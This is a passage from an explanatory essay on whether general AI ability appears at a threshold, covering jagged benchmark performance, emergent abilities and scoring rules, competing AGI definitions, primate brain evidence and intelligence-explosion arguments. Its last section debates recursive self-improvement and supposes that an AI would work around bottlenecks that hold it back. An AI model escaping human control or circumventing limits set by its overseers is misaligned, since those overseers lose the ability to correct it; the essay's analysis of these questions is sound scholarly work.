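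Taken literally, this standard wouldn't rank even Einstein above the toddler, because toddlers are better at picking up the accent of a new language. But suppose Einstein leads by 50 points on each of 99 tasks and the toddler leads by 50 points on accents. The toddler comes out ahead only if accents get more than half of the total weight, and hardly anyone would defend that. The weights are a choice, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel say, but nearly all sensible choices can still produce the same ranking.

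The ranking of two systems is undisputed when one beats the other on every task, and how often this happens depends on how correlated the tasks are. If n tasks are unrelated and there are no ties, the chance for two randomly chosen systems is 2/2ⁿ. If every pair of tasks has a correlation of 0.5 and the scores follow a bell curve, the chance is 2/(n + 1).

| Number of tasks | Unrelated tasks | Correlation of 0.5 |
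|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 100 | practically zero | 2% |

With ten tasks, the correlation makes an undisputed ranking about 90 times more likely, which supports Alexander's view that a bundle of related abilities is worth naming. With 100 tasks, even these fairly strong correlations leave almost every pair unranked, as one would expect from the premise that there are very many goals. Pairs like Einstein and a toddler are easier to rank than these figures suggest, because their abilities are much further apart than those of two people chosen at random.

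### How uneven current models are

AI researchers call a mix of very strong and surprisingly weak abilities "jagged". *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which management consultants did better with AI on some realistic tasks and worse on others that looked similar.

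*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 recent models for such weaknesses, using 544 questions that are easy for people. One question is how many coffee mugs in a pictured row have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, an original and three close variants. At least three out of four people had to answer each original correctly. Because the researchers kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong, the exam shows that weaknesses exist, but not how often they matter in everyday use.

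The best five models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. On average, they answered all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, 16 correct answers in a row, 86 per cent of the time. Across all 18 models, 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow points. More reasoning time helped much less with these visual errors. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score from 55 to 98 per cent on mathematics and algorithms, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on vision.

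The people who answered the original questions were right 90.8 per cent of the time, so the leading models did better than a typical person on a single try. Kelly and colleagues didn't test people for consistency, but if human slips were random, someone with that accuracy would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 21 per cent of the time. The models' 86 per cent therefore doesn't show that they are less reliable than people.

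Comparing which exam questions were hard for people and for the models gives better evidence that the models are strange to us. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for the models. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The models are also strange in similar ways, since those from different companies tended to fail on the same question within a group. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

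The consistency scores by category, in per cent, show how a partial order works with real models. These are the four best overall:

| Model | Mathematics and algorithms | Reasoning and language | Spatial and positional | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3 | 88.9 | 90.1 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 96.0 | 83.7 | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 97.5 | 83.3 | 86.4 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 73.9 |

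GPT-6.2 Astra matches or beats all 17 other models in every category, so it comes first under any weighting. The other three can't be ranked without weights, because each beats each of the others in at least one category. Of the 153 possible pairs among the 18 models, 111 have an order that doesn't depend on the weights. On these questions, then, most pairs are more like Einstein and the toddler, who can be ranked without weights, than like Einstein and Beethoven, who can't. However, some differences are smaller than the sampling error, and narrower categories would leave more pairs unranked.

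### Whether the unevenness is shrinking

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose an index of unevenness that takes human performance as the baseline. For each task, they calculate how many standard deviations a model is above or below the human average, and call this z. The index is the spread of these values over N tasks:

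$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar{z})^2}$$

Here z̄ is the model's average z. A model that is equally far above people at everything has a J of 0. They illustrated this with a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, so J was 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was 2.29 above in mathematics and 0.47 above on the puzzles, so J fell to 0.91.

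Two tests are far too few to establish a trend, and the index, J, tends to fall as models improve because of how it is calculated. To keep extreme scores from dominating it, Morris and colleagues count any score more than three standard deviations above the human average as three. Once a model passes that level on every task, J is 0, even if the model is barely past it on one task and far past it on another.

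The scores in *Humanity's First Exam* suggest the same thing but have a similar problem. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the gap between the best and worst of the four categories shrank from 51 to 21 points. Fable 5.2 improved in all four, but by far the most in vision and spatial reasoning. A score that is already high has little room to rise, so the weak categories are bound to catch up if they keep improving.

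OpenAI's figures for its own research show how much depends on the measure. EconoTimes reports that between March and October 2026, agents' unaided success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The gap between the two rates grew from 10 to 11 percentage points, but the ratio of the first to the second fell from 1.8 to 1.3.

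Unevenness within benchmarks could also shrink while the difference between benchmarks and ordinary work grows. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of task that benchmark scores suggest models can complete 80 per cent of the time with the length OpenAI and Google have observed internally. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's, and Naam finds that the discrepancy is growing. Those estimates are extrapolated from a capability index, which may account for part of the discrepancy. Naam attributes it to benchmarks favouring tasks a computer can mark right or wrong, whereas real work is messier.

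Not every improvement to a model helps with every task. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists findings that larger models can do worse on certain benchmarks and that extra reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* examines one possible cause of such unevenness in a small network that predicted the next board in a series. A good prediction depended on a sum calculated from the current board. The network learned to calculate these sums reliably for only some boards, which accounted for part of the unevenness in its predictions. In a large model, researchers rarely know which intermediate steps to check.

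Morris and colleagues expect unevenness to last, though they acknowledge the opposite view, that a sufficiently advanced AI could teach itself whatever it was bad at. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect it to last. They think people will probably keep some advantages as long as machines are built differently from brains, so they consider savant systems more likely than a superintelligence that is better than people at virtually everything.

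That conclusion doesn't follow from unevenness alone. On the two tests in the Google DeepMind example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the average human test-taker had no undisputed ranking, because each did better on one test. Gemini 3 Pro beat the human average on both, though its abilities were still uneven. Because machines are built differently from us, there is good reason to expect their strengths and weaknesses to differ from ours, but a machine's weakest ability could still reach the human level.

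## Whether general ability appears at a critical size

If general ability depended on a critical size, developers who kept enlarging a model would see its ability change little for a long time and then jump. Between 2020 and 2022, language models seemed to follow this pattern on some tasks. Some people think brains did the same when apes evolved into humans.

### Sudden jumps in test scores

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. The paper collects dozens of examples from several companies' models. On a graph of score against model size, the score stays near chance, then rises well above it.

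One of their examples is arithmetic in GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, is the source of these scores for three-digit addition:

| Parameters | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% |
| 13 billion | 8% |
| 175 billion | 80% |

Wei and colleagues say the ability emerged at 13 billion parameters. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, call the improvement at 13 billion slight and the one at 175 billion sudden. OpenAI trained no version of GPT-3 between those two sizes, so the scores can't show whether accuracy jumped or climbed steadily from one to the other.

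The list that Wei and colleagues compiled doesn't point to one size at which abilities arrive together:

| Ability | Model | Parameters at which it emerged |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, with written working | LaMDA | 40 million |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
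| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

The largest of these sizes is 13,500 times the smallest. The size needed for a given ability also varied between models. A version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 didn't, even with 175 billion. Wei and colleagues suggested that better training data and design might explain the difference, and wrote that they weren't claiming that any ability requires a specific scale.

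The last row of the table fits the idea of a threshold best. GPT-3 did no better than chance on that test at any size, and its developers suspected a flaw in the model's design. A larger model, PaLM, later succeeded without the redesign they had proposed. Scores that stay flat as models grow are therefore weak evidence that a method has reached its limit.

### How scoring rules create jumps

Many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power.

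| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

If each row is a larger model, accuracy per token improves by less than a quarter from top to bottom, while fully correct answers go from rare to routine. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real models aren't independent, but they found that assuming independence reproduces the shape of the published curves.

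Short tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets each token right half the time would get about one in 1,000 ten-token answers right. On a 100-question test, it would probably score zero and seem to have no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size, and when they added more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92 per cent of the jumps reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing rules, which require either an exact match or the right choice from a list. Small networks for recognising handwritten digits improved smoothly with size, but the researchers produced a jump in their scores by giving credit only for getting a whole set of images right.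 *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) extends the argument to models that always choose from their few top-ranked tokens, and finds that longer answers make the jump sharper.

All-or-nothing marking is often the right choice. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person, so a model can become useful quite suddenly as its accuracy slowly improves. But each task has its own threshold, and there needn't be one for ability in general. A model that gets 99 per cent of tokens right, for example, will get 90 per cent of ten-token answers fully right but only 37 per cent of 100-token ones.

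Schaeffer and colleagues didn't claim to have explained every jump. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought their work didn't fully dispel the notion of emergence.

### Jumps that survive a change of scoring rule

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. The models had between 300 million and 32 billion parameters. On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which contain exam questions and school mathematics problems, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

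Du and colleagues tested whether the marking was responsible by measuring the probability that each model gave to the correct option on the two exam benchmarks. That probability also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. A third measure, the Brier score, began to improve earlier, but they argue that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a model has become better at the task.

Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all started to improve when their loss fell to about 2.2. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in small models that learned to recall sequences, although the smallest was a partial exception. The threshold is therefore in loss rather than size, and a smaller model can reach it through longer training, at least if it is large enough to get its loss that low. Scores climb gradually after the threshold instead of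 jumping. The figure of 2.2 applies only to one mixture of text and one way of dividing it into tokens.

Luck can look like an effect of size, because developers usually train only one large model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small models at each size, changing only the random choices made at the start of training. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes they split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, and the groups remained distinct under a continuous scoring rule. As the models got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually.

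Suppose successful models score 90 and failed ones score 5. If the chance of success rises from 40 per cent at one size to 60 per cent at the next, the average score rises from 39 to 56. But someone who trains one model of each size has a 36 per cent chance of seeing the score leap from 5 to 90.

Zhao and colleagues also found one change that really was abrupt. Below a certain size, no model learned to add the longer numbers. When they made the network deeper, the successful group appeared suddenly at three layers. This is a size threshold, but only for a single skill, and it was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

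Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models for the cause of such jumps. They studied Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training, using ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, a model saw the digits 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8, and had to predict that 9 came next. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned this, but some of the smaller models never did.

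In the successful runs, the probability of the right answer rose sharply within a short stretch of training. The jump came at different times in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models. It coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. The model had learned to look back to the earlier sequence and copy what came next. When the researchers transferred the attention patterns of 16 components from the model just after the jump to the model just before it, the earlier model recovered most of the later one's performance.

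This is good evidence that small skills can appear abruptly, whatever the scoring rule, but not that general ability does. If a model learns thousands of skills, each suddenly but at a different point, its overall ability rises smoothly. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the smooth fall in loss is the sum of many small jumps like these. General ability would jump only if many skills depended on the same missing piece. One candidate is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt. Sheng Lu and colleagues argued in 2024 that many supposedly emergent abilities come from in-context learning, but that it improves predictably as models grow.

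The shape of the curve can also depend on experimental details. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) finds that realistic changes to the training data, the task or the setup can replace steady improvement with a different trend, and that on some tasks larger models do worse. An overview from October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

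Even where an ability depends on size, the size needed keeps falling. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, estimated that about every 3.3 months, developers can match the best open models with a model half the size. At that rate, an ability that needs 175 billion parameters today would need about 14 billion in a year. The estimate depends on the benchmarks used, and factual knowledge seems to be an exception. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that newer models knew no more facts than older ones of the same size. A model does need to be large to remember many facts, but its knowledge grows gradually with size, with scores rising by about 15 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters.

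### What "emergence" should mean

Krakauer and colleagues think this debate uses the wrong idea of emergence. In physics, a property is emergent if it allows a simpler description at a higher level. For example, engineers can use water's pressure and density to predict how it will flow, without following each molecule. Emergence in this sense doesn't require an abrupt change, and an abrupt change isn't enough to show it. A program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds the last piece, but that doesn't make its sudden success emergent.

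They also question the comparison with water boiling at a critical temperature, because temperature is one quantity, whereas a model's "scale" combines billions of parameters with a huge and varied collection of text.

Krakauer and colleagues want evidence that a language model has formed compact internal concepts and uses them. They discuss OthelloGPT, a small model trained on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had developed an internal representation of the board, although nobody had shown it one. The representation did not come from making the model larger. It may be less compact than it first seemed, since a later study described it as a large set of separate rules of thumb.

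They distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence. A pocket calculator has many capabilities, but a mathematician shows intelligence by reusing a few ideas on many different problems, which they call doing "more with less". In 2025 they considered emergent intelligence unproven in language models. They think rising test scores can't establish it, whether the rise is sudden or slow. But they don't say how compact a model's concepts would have to be, so their definition doesn't give a threshold either.

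### The "Sparks" paper

The best-known claim that a particular model showed signs of general intelligence comes from *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, who had access to GPT-4 before its release. They used some standard benchmarks and also invented tasks they thought were unlikely to be in its training text. They asked it to prove in rhyming verse that there are infinitely many prime numbers, to draw a unicorn using a programming language for technical diagrams, and to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They also gave it programming problems and stories about people with false beliefs, and let it use tools such as a search engine. The unicorns became more recognisable as OpenAI continued to train the model.

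"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" called GPT-4 an early and still incomplete version of AGI. By "sparks" it didn't mean that the model had passed a threshold, and it said GPT-4 didn't come close to doing everything a person can. GPT-4 made mistakes in short sums when it had to answer without writing out the steps, had trouble planning ahead, and couldn't learn from experience after its training.

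Critics objected mainly to the method. Other researchers couldn't repeat the tests, because Microsoft's team had used an unreleased version of the model. OpenAI hadn't disclosed the training text, so nobody outside the company could check whether it contained similar puzzles. Many of the examples were single conversations, which show what the model can do but not how often it fails. Bubeck and colleagues themselves called their approach "somewhat subjective and informal". Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told *The New York Times* that big companies were using the format of a research paper for publicity.

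The paper provides little evidence about whether general ability appears at a critical size, even if its description of GPT-4 is right. OpenAI hadn't published GPT-4's parameter count, and the researchers didn't test a series of models that differed only in size.

### No agreed date for general intelligence

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, argued in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived. According to Johnson, writing for the university, they looked for breadth across many fields and depth within them, as people do when they judge each other. They divided the evidence into three levels. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, and the second includes gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which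 they don't require for AGI because hardly any human achieves it. They concluded that the best models had reached the first two levels.

They didn't claim that this had happened at a definite moment. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". They think people can recognise clear cases without one, such as that a human has general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

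Several philosophers objected in the comments on that page. Daniel Story pointed out that the *Nature* article starts from a definition based on what humans can do, then dismisses the demand for physical skills as biased towards humans. Tim Maudlin argued that a big enough table of ready-made answers could in principle produce all the right outputs without being intelligent. In his view, correct outputs are evidence of intelligence only when combined with other knowledge of how a system works.

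Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, rejected the claim more completely. He argued that engineers design language models to produce text that looks like the product of thought, so it is circular to treat that text as evidence of thought. He would say that passing a law exam shows only that a model behaves as if it knows the law. This objection applies however well a model performs, so he would not accept any test score as evidence that general intelligence had arrived.

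Weeks earlier, Hassabis had said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that he wanted AI to be able to learn from a few examples, keep learning after training, and have better long-term memory, reasoning and planning. He thought this might take one or two more breakthroughs. Altman, by contrast, had said that AI was already starting to move past AGI towards superintelligence.

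At the other extreme, Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of a book by the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, dates general AI to the first large language models that people could talk to. He compares them with ENIAC, the general-purpose electronic computer of 1945, which he thinks differs only in degree from the enormously faster computers that followed. He thinks one could even defend a date in the 1940s, when engineers built the first machines that learned to predict sequences.

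| Who | When AI becomes general | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | With the first large language models, or arguably in the 1940s | It can attempt any task that someone can describe |
| Chen and colleagues | By February 2026 | Its breadth and depth match an individual person's |
| Hassabis | Five to ten years after January 2026 | It has every human cognitive ability, including those of the greatest scientists and artists |
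| LeCun | Never, if developers rely on language models | It can predict what will happen in the physical world |

Some of this disagreement is about definitions, which would matter less if the jump in ability were sharp enough. Suppose one person counts a lake as frozen when the ice can hold a cat, another when it can hold a person, and a third when it can hold a lorry. They would all name the same moment if the lake froze solid in an instant, but ice thickens gradually, so they name different days. Language models have likewise met some standards for AGI years before meeting others.

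A believer in the threshold could answer that the real jump is still to come. The breakthroughs Hassabis expects new methods to bring might produce one, but such a jump wouldn't show that existing methods have a critical size.

### Apes and humans

Brains seem to offer a clearer case. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an enlarged ape brain was enough to take humans to the Moon. In 2013, Yudkowsky had made a related argument from the pace of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* brought large practical gains, yet it didn't take ten times as long as the earlier step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He concluded that better minds don't require exponentially more effort, though he called this version of the comparison "incredibly oversimplified". His argument is about steady returns, so it doesn't depend on a jump in ability at any particular brain size.

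The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel supplied the best evidence that human brains have no special design. She and her colleagues dissolved brain tissue into a liquid and counted the cell nuclei in samples of the liquid. In 2009 they reported that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, close to the number expected for a primate brain of its size. Among primates, the number of neurons grows roughly in proportion to the brain's mass. In rodents, larger brains also have larger neurons, so a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. Herculano-Houzel therefore describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain.

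This supports the view that evolution didn't have to add a new part for science. It gives less support to a critical size, because the human brain lies on the same line as those of other primates. No particular number of neurons reliably brings general ability, either. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, though nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. Its cerebral cortex has only about 5.6 billion, compared with 16 billion in ours. But researchers using a different counting method found about 37 billion neurons in the equivalent part of a pilot whale's brain.

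Reaching the Moon is also an all-or-nothing measure, like a ten-token answer that must be entirely right. A species that could do almost everything required would still score zero. Comparing only apes and people also leaves out the brain sizes in between, just as GPT-3's arithmetic scores leave out intermediate model sizes. *Homo erectus*, with a brain roughly two-thirds the size of ours, made better stone tools than any living ape and may have used fire. If it had survived, the difference between apes and people might seem much more gradual.

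The timing is also a problem for the argument, because something other than brain size must explain when farming and modern science appeared. People have had brains about as large as ours for roughly 300,000 years. They began farming only about 12,000 years ago, after some 96 per cent of that time had passed, and modern science began a few centuries ago.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes human success to cumulative culture, the knowledge that each generation inherits, adds to and passes on. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he describes European explorers who starved in places where local people had lived for thousands of years. Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior in 1861 after eating nardoo, a fern that is safe to eat only when properly prepared. They had normal human brains but hadn't learned the full Aboriginal method of preparing it. Henrich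 also cites a 2007 experiment in which two-and-a-half-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on tests of space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning from a demonstration.

Agüera y Arcas similarly calls humanity's achievements collective. He mentions a 2006 study in which most people couldn't correctly draw the frame, pedals and chain of a bicycle, even though many of them owned one.

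A small improvement in copying can make a very large difference over time. Suppose each generation invents ten techniques and passes on a fraction f of everything it knows. The number of techniques eventually levels off at

$$\frac{10}{1-f}$$

If each generation discovers 10 new things and passes on half of what it knows, the total settles at 20. In an equally inventive group that passes on 90 per cent, it settles at 100, and in one that passes on 99 per cent, it settles at 1,000.

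Defenders of the size threshold can reply that it took a human brain to copy this well. Chimpanzees also learn from each other, but their culture accumulates little, and their smaller brains may be part of the reason. Unlike our ancestors, however, language models learn from text that already contains much of what humanity has accumulated, so developers don't have to wait for a larger model to benefit from it.

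Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a different objection in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). Evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, which has little to do with designing technology or accumulating culture. Since nothing had been selecting for these abilities, a few simple changes could plausibly have made an ape much better at them. Once the abilities began to help our ancestors survive, evolution could improve them quickly. AI developers, by contrast, try to make each model as useful as they can, so they should already have found most of the simple changes that would help a great deal.

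The strength of this objection depends on what developers optimise. The models on Wei and colleagues' list had mostly learned to predict text, and nobody had trained them specifically to add three-digit numbers. Their developers were somewhat like evolution, in that useful abilities arose as a by-product of another goal. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train directly for mathematics and programming, which leaves less room for surprises in those fields. There may be more room for surprises in fields where success is hard to measure and therefore hard to train for.

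## Whether self-improvement becomes self-sustaining

Fifteen years before Good wrote about an intelligence explosion, Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) compared minds with atomic piles, the early name for nuclear reactors. A chain reaction dies out if the pile is too small. Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to one produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a few were supercritical and might turn a single idea into a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could be made supercritical. He classed the comparison among "recitations tending to produce belief", not as evidence.

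The same arithmetic applies to Turing's chain reaction, in which ideas lead to more ideas inside one mind, and to Good's, in which machines design better machines.

### The multiplication factor

Suppose each improvement to AI leads, on average, to k further improvements of the same size. Those lead to k² more, then k³, and so on. If k is less than 1, the total is

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

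The total number of improvements, including the first, is therefore 2 if k is 0.5, 10 if k is 0.9, and 100 if k is 0.99. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

Crossing this threshold wouldn't look abrupt at the time. After 20 rounds, the total is about 19 if k is 0.99 and about 23 if k is 1.01. After 500 rounds, the totals are about 99 and 14,500.

Yudkowsky illustrates k with the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942. Fermi had calculated that the pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks, so the team used neutron-absorbing rods to hold it back. On 2 December they pulled one rod out in stages. At first the neutron count rose and levelled off after each pull. After the final pull of twelve inches it kept climbing, as Fermi had predicted. With k at 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes until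 the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

The count grew that slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products. The prompt neutrons alone had a k of 0.9946 and couldn't have kept the reaction going. If they alone had reached 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. So k determines whether a reaction sustains itself, but the reaction's speed also depends on how long each round takes. An AI that improves its own code might finish a round in days, while one that needs a new chip factory would take years.

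Yudkowsky describes three possible cases for AI:

| Case | Reason to expect it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| k below 1, a "fizzle" | Each further gain takes exponentially more computing power | Human-level AI is possible but seldom worth its cost, and life goes on much as before |
| k slightly above 1, "combustion" | The world economy has long grown by reinvesting its discoveries, and AIs simply join in | Growth speeds up gradually, until the economy doubles in somewhere between a month and a year |
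| k far above 1, an "explosion" | An AI can reinvest in its own hardware and algorithms, as people never could with their brains | One system becomes vastly more capable in a short time |

Yudkowsky adds in a footnote that uranium atoms aren't intelligent and that "no argument by analogy is intended". Fermi could predict which layer of the pile would make the reaction self-sustaining because he understood neutrons. Yudkowsky doesn't expect such precision for AI, but he hopes for a rough answer about whether self-improvement would become self-sustaining.

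### Good's argument in steps

Good's passage ends with the claim that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. Quotations often stop there, but Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) includes the rest of the sentence, in which Good adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell us how to control it. Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into a formal argument. Slightly simplified, it runs:

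1. People will build a machine that is more intelligent than any person.
2. An increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis.
3. Each machine will use this ability, and nothing will stop it.
4. This will continue for enough generations to add up to an enormous difference.
5. So there will be a machine as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

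If each machine designs one that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Chalmers considers such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion.

Chalmers also points out that the argument depends on how we measure intelligence. If three machines score 100, 110 and 121, each is 10 per cent better than the last. On a logarithmic scale, their scores rise by equal amounts, so each percentage gain is smaller than the one before. If the proportionality thesis is true on one scale, it is therefore almost certainly false on another. Chalmers responds by restricting the argument to scales that fit our intuitions about intelligence, but intuition is a poor guide to whether one machine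 is 10 per cent more intelligent than another.

### Whether the gains stay proportionate

Thorstad focuses on the proportionality thesis and the assumption that it will hold for long enough. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He objects that an intelligence explosion requires extraordinary growth sustained over several orders of magnitude, so the claim that one will happen needs extraordinary evidence.

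Chalmers's main evidence is a comparison between Turing and an average person. He writes that the difference in their design ability was relatively small, yet Turing's work led to the computer and the average person's led to nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about later stages. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. Thorstad adds that Turing's achievement is a reason to doubt that the difference in design ability was small.

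Thorstad's best evidence for diminishing returns comes from research in other fields. American regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and less than one per billion in the 2000s. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish to catch go first. Replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't remove this problem, because a cleverer angler would also be left with the fish that are harder to catch.

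But falling productivity doesn't settle whether self-improvement would slow down. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, while research effort had to grow only 18-fold, or about four doublings. If better chips had supplied the extra research effort, they would have provided far more than was necessary. Self-improvement can sustain itself even as ideas become harder to find, as long as it increases research effort faster than the difficulty grows.

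Thorstad also argues that performance grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. For chess and Go, this conclusion depends on measuring players' strength in Elo points. Every additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad can fairly ask his opponents which scale they mean, but the same question applies to his own evidence.

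### Whether anything would hold a machine back

Thorstad also objects that a single bottleneck could stop the process. If only nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can be eliminated, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. Mining, building factories and generating electricity also take time. Yudkowsky answers that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks. An absorbing rod stops a pile because the uranium bricks can't push it back out, whereas an AI or a company would try to. This is a good reason to expect such agents to get around some obstacles, but a company that needs more electricity may still have to wait for a power station.

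François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", that no individual person can build an AI greater than themselves. In his view, civilisation does it, through the work of countless people using books, computers and accumulated science, and a single AI would likewise be one part of a larger system. In "The intelligence explosion revisited", Jebari and Lundborg (2018) similarly distinguish intelligence, which belongs to an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems that includes the use of tools.

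Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His main counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that had recently taught itself Go from scratch. In three days it surpassed everything people had learned about the game over many centuries. A single system can therefore outdo a civilisation at some problems, and Yudkowsky asked why AI research should be different.

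One answer is that Go provides quick, reliable feedback. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games against itself and learn at once who had won. An AI researcher with an idea for a better training method may need thousands of chips for weeks to find out whether it works. Yudkowsky partly accepted this. He guessed that if researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster but their computers did not speed up to match, progress might be only 50 times faster. That would still be an enormous change, and his estimate contradicts Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI.

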